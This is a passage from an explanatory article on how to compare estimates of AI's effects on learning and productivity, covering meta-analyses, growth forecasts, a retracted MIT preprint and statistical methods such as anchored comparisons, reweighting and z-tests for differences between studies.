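Bartoš and colleagues then widened the analysis in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* (2026), collecting 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses. After correction for selection, the average effect is 0.196 standard deviations, about a third of the uncorrected figure. The 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, runs from 0.000 to 0.323.

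The prediction interval is far wider, from −1.521 to 1.908. If true effects follow a bell curve, about two in five new studies would have a negative true effect. Bartoš and colleagues looked for groups of studies with consistent benefits and found none. Studies published before and after 2023 gave similar results. They conclude that claims of general learning gains are premature.

A narrower review found much less sign of selection. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics teaching, updated every two months. The November 2026 version covers 37 studies and finds an average effect of 0.52. Bayesian model averaging gives a corrected effect of 0.50, with weak evidence against publication bias. The interval runs from 0.00 to 0.72, which includes the broader review's corrected effect of 0.196, so the two results do not contradict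 each other.

Correcting for publication selection does not fix a poor comparison group, because the statistical methods would still treat the study as a good estimate of the effect. Lawson and colleagues, whose work the NEPC article describes, checked the studies behind two meta-analyses of ChatGPT, one of them the retracted paper. In most of those studies, the students with ChatGPT and the control group did not receive comparable teaching, so a gain could have come from the different lessons.

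### A result that many people cited before MIT disowned it

Meta-analysts assume that each study reports real data. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a preprint called "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation". According to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing*, the preprint claimed that an AI tool at a materials science laboratory had greatly increased productivity and discoveries but made staff less happy.

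The paper seemed to fill a gap in the evidence, since most studies of AI at work concerned programming, writing or customer support. *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered it. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* reports that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited it, and that two leading MIT economists praised it. It was under submission to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

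After an internal review, MIT announced in May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the veracity of the research" and that the paper should be withdrawn from public discussion (*Assuring an accurate research record*, 2025). The preprint server removed the paper, citing doubts about the data and incomplete ethics approval, according to a note The Atlantic added to its coverage.

None of the statistical methods above would have caught this. A funnel plot can show whether a group of results looks lopsided, but not whether any one result is genuine. Coupé and Wu did not include the paper, so their 17% figure is unaffected, but a reader who used the paper as a benchmark for scientific work had no other study to compare it with.

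Withdrawing a paper does not correct the reports and forecasts that have already used its numbers, but researchers can correct a meta-analysis that they update regularly. The latest version of *LLAMA LIMA* added five studies and removed two, and the average effect fell from 0.57 to 0.52.

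## Forecasts that take their inputs from other studies

Economists who forecast how much AI will add to growth need an average effect of AI on a task, and most take it from published studies. But a forecast also depends on assumptions about how many tasks AI affects and how widely people use it, and these can matter more than the average effect.

### One formula, two forecasts

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, and Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, forecast the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Both used the same formula:

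TFP gain = share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks where AI is profitable × average saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

The formula rests on Hulten's theorem, under which a small percentage fall in the cost of some tasks raises the economy's productivity by that percentage times the tasks' share of GDP. The formula's last term reflects the assumption that AI saves only labour. If wages are half the cost of a task, a 20% saving in labour cuts its total cost by 10%.

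The inputs below come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online comparison that lets readers change the assumptions.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap, in logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
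| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | 100% |

The four ratios multiply to give the tenfold gap, so each ratio's share of the gap can be measured by its logarithm. The saving in labour costs, which comes from studies of AI at work, accounts for about a sixth of the gap. Exposure and profitability together account for 80%.

Even the 3% in the fourth row comes from a difference between two versions of Acemoglu's paper, not a real disagreement. Aghion and Bunel took the 57% from a 2024 draft, and the published version uses 53.5%. The draft's forecast was 0.71% over ten years, and a 2024 Marginal Revolution blog post, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, warned readers that this meant 0.07 points a year. Someone who mistook the ten-year figure for an annual one might think the draft agreed with Aghion and Bunel, who forecast 0.68 points a year.

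### Where the 27% comes from

According to Aghion and Bunel, Acemoglu averaged the results of two studies, Noy and Zhang's writing experiment (40%) and the customer-support study (14%). He left out the first Copilot experiment (55.8%) because its task was too narrow.

The 40% is a time saving and the 14% is an output gain, so their average of 27% mixes two measures. The table converts both to the same unit and uses the new average in the formula.

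| Unit | Writing | Customer support | Average | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, as in the forecast | 40% | 14% | 27% | 0.66% |
| Time saving | 40% | 12% | 26% | 0.64% |
| Log points | 51 | 13 | 32 | 0.79% |
| Output gain | 67% | 14% | 40% | 0.99% |

The formula requires a fall in costs, so the time saving is the natural choice, though correcting the mistake hardly changes the forecast. Aghion and Bunel's 40% has the same problem. It is the average of 55.8%, 40% and 25%, but the 25% is a gain in output, not a time saving, which support agents reached after a few months with their assistant. Converting that gain to a time saving lowers the average to 39% and the forecast from 6.8% to 6.6%.

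Both studies behind the 27% also report an effect of offering workers AI, which already includes those who were offered it but didn't use it. If the 23% is meant to allow for workers who never use AI, the forecast counts their non-use twice.

Coupé and Wu criticise Acemoglu for relying on only two studies, though they mislabel the 57% as the share of jobs exposed to AI. They also point out that another well-known forecast, by Goldman Sachs economists Briggs and Kodnani (2023), took its effect from studies of older, non-generative AI. We can test how much the choice of studies matters by putting Coupé and Wu's pooled estimate, and the lower figure from one of their corrections for publication bias, into both forecasts.

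| Saving in labour costs | Acemoglu's other inputs | Aghion and Bunel's other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| As published (27% and 40%) | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| 17% (pooled estimate) | 0.42% | 2.9% |
| 7.4% (corrected estimate) | 0.18% | 1.3% |

Even when both forecasts use 17%, one is still seven times the other. The 17% is also an awkward input because it combines time, output and quality. If we treat it as an output gain, the equivalent time saving is 14.5%, and the forecast that uses Acemoglu's other inputs falls to 0.36%.

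### Exposure and profitability

The gap between 20% and 60% is mostly a design difference, because the estimates define exposure in two ways. The 20% matches an estimate by Eloundou and colleagues, who rated whether AI could significantly reduce the time each task takes. Another study that rated tasks found 18.5% for advanced countries. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated the abilities that jobs require and found about 60% for the United States and 68% for the United Kingdom. Aghion and Bunel also had to assume that a share of tasks is about the same as a share of GDP.

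The two profitability figures are based on the same study. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that, at current costs, American firms would profit from using AI in 23% of the tasks that involve computer vision, such as inspecting products by camera. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% within ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach 80%. The disagreement is therefore about how far costs will fall over the next decade, and neither figure was measured on chatbots or coding tools.

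Aghion and Bunel got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by combining the lowest values they found for each input, then the highest. They note that AI might also add to growth by speeding up the discovery of new ideas, and that weak competition among AI suppliers could hold growth back. Acemoglu's main caveat is that early studies tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. After allowing for harder ones, he lowered the draft's 0.71% to less than 0.55%.

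Aghion and Bunel based a second forecast on past technology booms. Productivity growth rose by 1.3 points a year in Europe during the spread of electricity, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom of the late 1990s. These are gains in labour productivity, or output per hour worked, so they can't be compared directly with their 0.68, which is a gain in TFP. In the simplest version of the model, where firms add capital as productivity rises, dividing a TFP gain by labour's share gives the gain in labour productivity. That turns 0.68 into 1.2 points, which is within the historical range.

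### Three scenarios on a common scale

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, worked out what different assumptions would imply for the American economy in 2030. They published the paper through the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude. They call the scenarios illustrative and attach no probabilities to them. To a first approximation, their formula is the same as Acemoglu's:

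TFP gain = labour's share × share of tasks AI affects × share of those tasks done with AI × gain per use, in logs

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per use, in log points | 30 | 45 | 80 |
| The same gain as a cost saving | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP gain by 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
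| GDP gain by 2030 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

For the substantial scenario, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%, and the full model gives 3.1%. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also invest in more capital.

Korinek and colleagues start the gains per use in mid-2026 at 30 to 45 log points, based on field trials and on firms at the frontier of AI use. That is about a quarter of what Anthropic's study of Claude conversations implies. The modest scenario keeps the gain at 30 log points, a cost saving of 26%, which matches the average of the two studies Acemoglu uses when both are expressed as time savings. The substantial scenario's saving of 36% is close to Aghion and Bunel's corrected 39%. These forecasts borrow similar effects and differ mostly in how much work AI reaches.

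Korinek and colleagues report total gains over six years, while the earlier forecasts cover ten, so the totals aren't directly comparable. The modest scenario's 0.7% is close to Acemoglu's 0.66%, but it accrues in little more than half the time. The MIT Stone Center converted the totals to annual rates with the formula ln(1 + total gain) ÷ 6, which gives 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 points a year for the three scenarios. Acemoglu's annual figure is 0.07 and Aghion and Bunel's is 0.68.

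This harmonisation has limits. An average rate doesn't show when the growth happens, and in the extreme scenario TFP grows by 7.3% in the last year alone. The comparison also converts the gains per use into productivity gains of 35%, 57% and 123%, but lists them in the same row as the other forecasts' cost savings of 27% and 40%. The matching cost savings are the 26%, 36% and 55% in the table above. The categories also differ slightly, since people may not use AI for every task on which it would be profitable.

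Korinek and colleagues also ran the model on the public's beliefs. They surveyed 10,980 American adults, and the median respondent expected AI to cut the time for a suitable task by about a third by 2030. The median GDP gain implied by people's answers was 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario, but respondents disagreed widely. About 30% expected no time saving, and 49% expected a saving of at least half.

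### A forecast from Claude conversations

Anthropic did not borrow its effect from earlier studies. It used the 80% time saving that Claude estimated from 100,000 conversations, as the introduction described, and scaled it up to the American economy:

1. The researchers took the tasks of each occupation from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what jobs involve, and had Claude estimate how much time workers spend on each. Programmers, for example, spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code.
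2. They gave each task the average speed-up in the conversations that matched it, in logs, and gave tasks that did not appear a speed-up of zero.
3. They weighted the tasks by their share of all wages and spread the total over ten years.

The result was an extra 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year. That is about equal to average growth since 2019, so growth would roughly double. METR summarises the calculation as 11% of tasks × ln(5), or about 17% in total, since an 80% time saving makes work five times as fast. (*AI Economics* gives larger inputs for Anthropic's forecast, probably because it describes a later revision.)

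Anthropic's forecast is about 16 times Acemoglu's once both are in TFP.

| | Acemoglu | Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | 20% | 11% | 0.55 |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 100% | 4.3 |
| Effect on a task | 27% | 161 log points | 6.0 |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 60% | 1.1 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 10.6% | 16 |

Here the effect on a task is the largest source of the gap, unlike in the comparison with Aghion and Bunel. Part of the difference between the two task effects comes from their units. The larger is six times the smaller as entered, five times if both are in log points and three times if both are time savings. Hulten's theorem holds for small changes, but for an 80% saving the result depends on how easily the faster work can replace other work, as Cunningham's calculations showed.

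*AI Economics* describes Acemoglu's and Anthropic's forecasts as roughly 16 times apart, but the figures it gives measure different things. Acemoglu's 0.06 points a year is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), while Anthropic's 0.7 to 1.8 points is growth in labour productivity. Converted to TFP, Anthropic's range is about 0.4 to 1.1 points, or 6 to 16 times Acemoglu's figure.

### Why the speed-up may not apply to the whole task

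METR mainly objects to the second step because an O*NET "task" is a group of tasks, and people may use Claude only for the ones it does well.

Suppose an office clerk spends ten hours a week preparing letters, memos and reports, which O*NET lists as one task. The clerk spends two of those hours turning notes into memos, which Claude makes five times as fast. The clerk's conversations with Claude cover only the memos, so Anthropic's method would apply the fivefold speed-up to all ten hours and predict that the work now takes two. It actually takes 8.4 hours, a saving of 16% instead of 80%.

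The clerk may also write more memos because each one now takes so little time. The group could then still take ten hours a week, and the problem would not be visible in the time shares. METR concludes that a very large speed-up on the observed tasks is compatible with a very small gain in value.

O*NET mostly describes work as it was before AI, so the estimate resembles uplift on old tasks, which would normally make it too low. METR thinks the selection within each group outweighs this and that the estimate is probably too high. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) applies Anthropic's definition to METR staff's work with coding agents and, for similar reasons, treats the time saving as a soft upper limit on the true gain.

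Anthropic notes that its forecast leaves out the work people do after a chat ends, and assumes that everyone adopts AI within ten years and that models stop improving. Anthropic therefore calls it an exercise, not a prediction, and says it could be a rough lower bound if models keep getting better.

Within two months, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) revised the forecast using estimates of how often Claude succeeds at what people ask. Claude succeeded at most tasks, but less often at those that would take a person longest, where success saves the most time. Allowing for failures cut the forecast gain in labour productivity from 1.8 to about 1.0 points a year, according to gend.co's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Productivity*. The report also tried different assumptions about how easily one task can replace another, but METR notes that it still gives every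 task in an O*NET group the same speed-up, so the objection about the clerk's memos still applies.

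## Methods that make comparisons more reliable

Researchers planning a new study can design it for comparison with an earlier one, while forecasters and reviewers have to work with existing results. The methods below are ordered from strongest to weakest. Each gives researchers less control over the comparison than the one before and requires them to assume more.

### Testing the old treatment again

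The most reliable method is to test the new and old tools in the same study. Researchers randomly assign people to the new tool, the old tool or no tool, and measure everyone in the same way over the same period. Differences in study design or setting then can't explain the gap between the two tools, though chance still can. Merali compared 13 AI models this way, and METR's November 2026 pilot compared two.

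A benchmark group makes the comparison more reliable only if it gets the same treatment as the people in the earlier study. That is often impossible with AI, because companies withdraw old models and update the ones they keep.

Comparing two tools also takes more people than comparing one tool with none, because the gap is smaller. In the invented office, the new tool saves new employees 15 minutes over no tool but only 5 minutes over the older one. The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting a gap a third as large takes nine times as many people.

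### Head Start and the children who went elsewhere

People in a control group also sometimes get the treatment. Kline and Walters (2015), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, used data on Head Start, the American government's preschool programme for poor children, to show how much this can matter. In 2002, a lottery decided which of more than 4,000 applicants would get a place. The winners' lead in test scores was modest and soon faded, and many commentators concluded that Head Start does not work.

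But about a third of the children who lost the lottery went to other preschools, many of which also received public money. Kline and Walters estimated that attending Head Start raised first-year scores by 0.247 standard deviations among children who attended because they won a place. Of these children, 34% would otherwise have gone to another preschool and 66% would have stayed at home. The 0.247 is therefore an average of two effects:

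0.247 = 0.34 × (effect compared with other preschools) + 0.66 × (effect compared with home care)

Kline and Walters estimated the effect compared with home care at about 0.35. That implies an effect of about 0.05 compared with other preschools, and their direct estimates of that effect were not distinguishable from zero.

Suppose researchers test another preschool programme in a town with no other preschools and find a gain of 0.35. The new programme looks about 40% more effective than Head Start, although both do equally well for a child who would otherwise stay at home. Kline and Walters suggest that this kind of mismatch may help explain why older studies of Head Start found larger benefits than the lottery study did. Most of the older studies compared Head Start with home care, and fewer alternatives existed at the time.

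The right figure depends on the question. A government deciding whether to add Head Start places needs the 0.247 estimate, because new places would also draw some children from other preschools. It should also count the money it saves at those preschools. Head Start returns $1.10 in benefits for each dollar of net cost if the government ignores that saving, and $1.84 if it counts it.

The lottery alone gives the 0.247 and the 34%, but not the two separate effects. To estimate those effects, Kline and Walters had to model how families choose a preschool. They assumed that families' unobserved reasons for choosing are related to test scores in the same way in every group of families. Another team, using different assumptions and only one of the tests, estimated a gain of 0.21 compared with home care. Both teams found that most of the benefit went to children who would have stayed at home, but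 their estimates of that benefit differed.

The same arithmetic applies to AI trials whose control groups work as usual. If 40% of new employees in the invented office's control group use the older AI tool, the group averages 56 minutes per summary, and the new tool, at 45 minutes, saves 20%. If 80% use the older tool a year later, the average falls to 52 minutes and the saving to 13%, even though summaries with the new tool still take 45 minutes. Readers can correct for this only if researchers record which tools the control group used and how often.

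### Running one protocol at several sites

Researchers who can't retest the old treatment can agree on one design and use it in several places. These harmonised studies differ only in setting, so any gap in their results beyond chance comes from that. Slough and Tyson recommend first repeating the same design elsewhere and only then changing it, so that researchers can measure how much each change matters.

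*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) analyses one of the largest examples, a programme run by the energy company Opower. Opower mails households a letter that compares their energy use with their neighbours' and suggests ways to save. It tested the letter in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million American households.

The letter was nearly identical everywhere, yet the fall in electricity use ranged from 0.5% to 2.6% across sites, with an average of 1.31%. The standard deviation of the results was 0.45 percentage points, while the typical standard error was only 0.18, so chance explains little of the spread. A company that relied on one site's result could easily have been wrong by a third.

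Harmonised studies can also show what differences in results depend on. An article from the IGC, a research centre for economic development, describes a calculation repeated in 142 census samples from around the world. It estimates how much more likely women are to have a third child if their first two are of the same sex. The effect ranged from slightly below zero to 15 percentage points, and it was larger in samples where more women had finished secondary school.

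Studies that use the same protocol can still differ in their participants and tasks. When METR repeated its slowdown trial in late 2025, it kept much the same instructions, but those instructions could not ensure that similar people submitted similar tasks.

### Anchored comparisons

Two studies of different tools sometimes share a control condition. Researchers can then compare the tools through that control. If one trial compares tool A with control C and another compares tool B with C, then

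effect of A compared with B = (effect of A compared with C) − (effect of B compared with C)

The standard error of an anchored comparison is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two trials, so the comparison is always less precise than either trial. Percentage changes have to be converted to log points before subtracting.

Bucher, Guyatt and colleagues (1997), in *The results of direct and indirect treatment comparisons in meta-analysis*, proposed this method for medical trials. It replaces comparing the people who received A in one trial with the people who received B in another. Bucher and colleagues warn that such a comparison is no better than an observational study, because nobody assigned people at random between the two trials. *Indirect comparisons*, a survey of medical reviews, found that 26 of 237 reviews compared treatments indirectly, some by simply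 adding up the results of the treatment groups.

Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes in the first GitHub Copilot experiment, and engineers with AI took 96 minutes in the Google trial. The shortcut of comparing these times directly suggests that Copilot users need 26% less time. This can mislead because the two groups did different tasks, and the control groups took 161 and 114 minutes. The anchored comparison instead uses each study's estimated effect relative to its control group, which is 82 log points for Copilot and 24 for Google's tools. The gap of 58 log points means 44% less time with Copilot than with Google's tools.

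The standard error of that gap is about 41 log points, mostly because the Copilot estimate is imprecise. The gap is 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

The comparison also assumes that both trials had the same control condition and that their participants did not differ in ways that change the effect. Neither assumption is safe here. Although both control conditions can be called "no AI", the Copilot control group consisted of freelancers who could search the web, while Google's consisted of employees working with the company's own software.

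Even medical trials with a shared placebo can give a misleading anchored comparison. In their own example, Bucher and colleagues compared two drug regimens for preventing a form of pneumonia in people with HIV. The anchored comparison suggested that one regimen cut the odds of illness by 63% relative to the other, while trials that compared the two directly found a 36% lower risk. The difference might be due to chance (p = 0.11), but a doctor relying on the anchored figure would have expected a much larger benefit than the direct trials found.

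An anchor can also link a new result to an old one. METR found that people with Claude Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Claude Opus 4.6. If another trial found that people with Opus 4.6 did the same task 1.5 times as fast as people without AI, then people with Fable 5 would be an estimated 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7 times as fast as people without AI. The less similar the two groups with Opus 4.6 were, the less reliable this estimate would be.

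### Reweighting to a common population

If two studies differ in who took part, researchers can recalculate one of them for the other's mix of people:

effect in the new population = sum over groups of (group's share of the new population × effect in that group)

At Microsoft, Copilot raised pull requests by 39% among developers with shorter tenure and 13% among those with longer tenure. For a firm where four in five developers have long tenure, the benchmark would be 0.2 × 39% + 0.8 × 13%, or about 18%, instead of Microsoft's overall 27%. (This treats the two groups as equally productive without Copilot.)

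Egami and Hartman, in *Elements of External Validity*, set out what has to be true for this to work:

- Once researchers account for the traits they measured, the people in the study respond to the treatment as people in the new population would.
- Every kind of person in the new population also appears in the study.
- The place and time change the effect only through features that researchers measured.

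Reweighting usually makes estimates less precise as well, because it relies more heavily on some participants than on others. Egami and Hartman reanalysed an experiment in Miami in which canvassers talked to voters about transgender people. Reweighting the results to represent all adults in Florida hardly changed the estimates but increased their standard errors.

### Early sites that overpredicted later ones

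Opower's trials offer a rare test of reweighting. Allcott had detailed data on 508,000 households from the first ten sites, where the letters cut electricity use by 1.7% on average. He used the data to predict the average effect at the next 101 sites, adjusting for traits such as electric heating, house size and how much electricity a household used compared with its neighbours.

His two methods of adjustment gave predictions that were 0.40 and 0.64 percentage points too high. The first error is about a third of the average effect across all 111 sites, and the second is about half. The predictions for individual sites showed no correlation with the actual effects.

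Allcott traced much of the error to how sites came to join the programme. Electricity companies in wealthier and more environmentally minded areas signed up earlier, and their customers responded more to the letters. Companies also tended to start with heavy users, who have more to save. For-profit companies mostly joined later and saw smaller effects.

Some of these causes vary between places, so data on individual households cannot reveal them. Allcott also predicted the result at each of the first ten sites from the other nine. Using the average of the other nine gave a typical error of 0.33 points, and adjusting for household traits raised it to between 0.41 and 0.46.

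Early sites can also understate later effects. Allcott notes that organisations keen to try new programmes may already run similar ones, so a new one adds less. Companies that volunteer for early AI trials may have unusually enthusiastic staff, or staff who already use AI and have less to gain. Microsoft, which owns the company that sells Copilot, accounted for 64% of the weight in the 26% estimate. Adjusting for developers' tenure would not show whether Microsoft is typical in other ways.

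### Weak evidence from home or strong evidence from elsewhere

If reweighting is unreliable, a decision-maker may prefer less rigorous evidence from a setting similar to their own. Pritchett and Sandefur (2013), in *Context Matters for Size*, make this case for development policy. In their hypothetical example, official guidance would direct a Brooklyn school principal to a randomised trial in Boise, Idaho, over careful non-randomised research on schools much more like the principal's own.

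Pritchett and Sandefur note that simple comparisons, such as test scores in large and small classes, give very different answers in different countries, so either the true effects or the biases must differ. Anyone who applies one country's experimental result everywhere assumes that the true effect is constant and only the bias varies. Pritchett and Sandefur find that researchers rarely state this assumption, let alone defend it.

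A borrowed experiment and a weak local study are therefore both likely to be wrong, and the better choice is the one with the smaller expected error:

- The borrowed experiment is wrong by the difference between the two places, plus chance.
- The local study is wrong by its bias, plus chance.

*Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2015) compares evidence on policies including microcredit, migration and education. Non-experimental evidence from the same place had smaller errors than experimental evidence from elsewhere. Pritchett and Sandefur still want many more experiments, but run locally and with fewer claims about the rest of the world.

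Allcott's data support the opposite conclusion. For the first ten Opower sites, he calculated what researchers would have found without a control group. One method compared households before and after the letters began, and another compared them with customers of other electricity companies in the same state. The typical errors were 2.1 and 3.0 percentage points, six and nine times the error from predicting each site's effect with the average of the other nine. He concludes that his findings are no reason to replace experiments with cheaper methods.

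The two results are compatible. Opower sent almost the same letter everywhere and the letter's effect was small, so changes in the weather and other outside events could outweigh it in a study without a control group. The effects of smaller classes or microcredit probably vary much more from place to place.

Suppose a company wants to know how much an autocomplete tool would help its own developers. It can borrow the 26% or compare developers before and after they adopt the tool, and a rough calculation shows that the choice can be close. If AI studies vary as much as medical ones, the true effects of two studies typically differ by about 31 log points. Adding the chance error in the 26% brings the borrowed figure's typical error to about 32 log points.

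The bias of a before-and-after comparison may be closer to 20 log points. At the three companies with Copilot experiments, the non-random estimate was 17 log points below the experimental one, though part of that gap may be due to chance. Demirer and colleagues' method gave a gain in commits of 21 log points for Docker, a tool without AI.

Given these numbers, the company should rely on its own comparison. An experiment at a similar firm with the same comparator and outcome measure would be a better guide if the standard deviation of true effects were below about 13 log points, instead of the 22 assumed here.

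### Testing whether two estimates differ

The weakest method is to put two published results in the same units and compare them without any adjustment. It assumes that neither the designs nor the settings differ in any way that matters. Even so, readers can at least check whether the gap is larger than chance would produce, using

z = (e₁ − e₂) ÷ √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

where e₁ and e₂ are the two estimates. A z beyond about 2 in either direction would occur by chance about 5% of the time if the true effects were equal.

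In METR's late-2025 estimates, the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (−15% to +9%).

1. In log points, the two estimates are −20 and −4, so the gap is 16.
2. The first interval runs from −48 to +9 log points. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is about 14. The same calculation gives 6 for the second.
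3. The standard error of the gap is √(14² + 6²), or about 16, so z is about 1.

A gap this large would occur by chance about a third of the time, so the data do not show that returning developers gained more than new ones. They also do not show that the two groups gained equally, because the 95% interval for the gap runs from −15 to +47 log points, which includes both no difference and a very large one.

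The table shows the same test for the 26% and 19% estimates, with effects expressed as output per hour and standard errors in brackets. The standard error of the 26% estimate is 10.3 percentage points, or about 8 log points.

| Comparison | First effect | Second effect | Gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning and new developers, late 2025 | +20 (14) | +4 (6) | 16 (16) | 1.0 |
| Three companies and slowdown trial, as usually quoted | +23 (8) | −17 (8) | 40 (11) | 3.6 |
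| Three companies and slowdown trial, effects of the offer | +5 (3) | −17 (8) | 22 (9) | 2.6 |

A gap as large as the one in the second row would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The third row uses the effect of the offer for both studies, and the gap is still unlikely to be due to chance.

But z does not show what caused the gap. A value of 3.6 could equally come from differences in the outcome measures, the developers' experience or the tools.

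The formula also assumes that the two estimates are independent, but METR's are not, because ten developers took part in both trials. Treating them as independent gives a z of 2.3 for the change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup. If the same developers tend to do well or badly with AI in both trials, the true standard error of the difference is smaller and z is larger.

### Two shortcuts that fail

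Readers often compare the significance levels of two results instead of testing the difference between them. Gelman (2005), in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, describes seeing this mistake in work by a leading political scientist and by a psychologist within a couple of weeks. Gelman and Stern (2006) warn against it in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*.

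Results with p = 0.048 and p = 0.052 are practically the same, although they fall on opposite sides of the arbitrary 5% threshold. Much larger differences in p-values can also be due to chance. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares a result with p = 0.2, which most researchers would dismiss, and one with p = 0.005, which most would call strong evidence. The first is 1.28 standard errors from zero and the second is 2.81. If they come from two identical experiments, the difference of 1.53 has a standard error of √2, so its z-score is only about 1.1.

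Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a better shortcut, but it is too cautious. In the third row of the table, the intervals just touch at about −2 log points. A reader might conclude that the results are compatible, although a gap that large between the estimates would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred.

### Choosing the yardstick before seeing the result

Even with a correct test, researchers can still choose which earlier study to compare their result with. Suppose a new trial finds that an AI tool raises output by 30%. That is more than twice the 14% in customer support, slightly more than the 26% at the three companies and less than a quarter of the 126% that the first Copilot experiment implies. A company selling the tool could accurately quote the first comparison, and a sceptic could accurately quote the last.

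Researchers can avoid choosing a benchmark to suit their results by naming it before they see the results, ideally in a public registration that also states the units and the test they will use. They then have to report the comparison even if it is unflattering.

Another option is to collect forecasts. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, point out that readers often judge a result by how surprising it is, but that science has no systematic record of what people believed beforehand. They expect such a record to help in three ways:

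- It would make results easier to interpret, because readers could see how far each one departs from earlier beliefs.
- It would reduce the bias against null results. If experts had predicted a large gain, finding none would be informative.
- It would improve the accuracy of predictions and the design of experiments.

Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes a website where researchers post a survey that takes 5 to 15 minutes, and other people, mostly academics, predict the study's results. Researchers can look at the predictions before they run the study, and may decide to measure something more carefully if forecasters disagree about it.

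Comparing a study's result with forecasts made beforehand avoids the design differences that can arise in comparisons with earlier studies, because forecasters predict the outcome of that same study, with its own participants, comparator and outcome measure.

But forecasters can be badly wrong, as they were in the slowdown trial and in DellaVigna and Linos's study of nudges. Beating a forecast makes a result surprising but doesn't show that the tool is better than another.

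### A checklist for "our effect is larger than that of study X"

1. **Are both effects in the same units?** If one is a time saving and the other an output gain, convert both to log points.
2. **Are they the same kind of effect?** An effect of use is normally larger than an effect of the offer, and an average of individual percentages can be far larger than the change in total output.
3. **What did each control group actually use?** If one group had web search or an older AI tool and the other had nothing, the gap may come from the comparator.
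4. **Did both studies measure the same outcome?** If one timed tasks and the other counted pull requests, no formula converts between them reliably.
5. **Who took part, when, and with which version of the tool?** If only these differ, the gap is a setting difference and may say something real about where AI helps.
6. **How many standard errors wide is the gap?** Below about 2, "larger" may be chance, even if only one of the two results is significant.
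7. **When did the researchers choose study X?** If they chose it after seeing their own result, look for the earlier studies they could have chosen instead.
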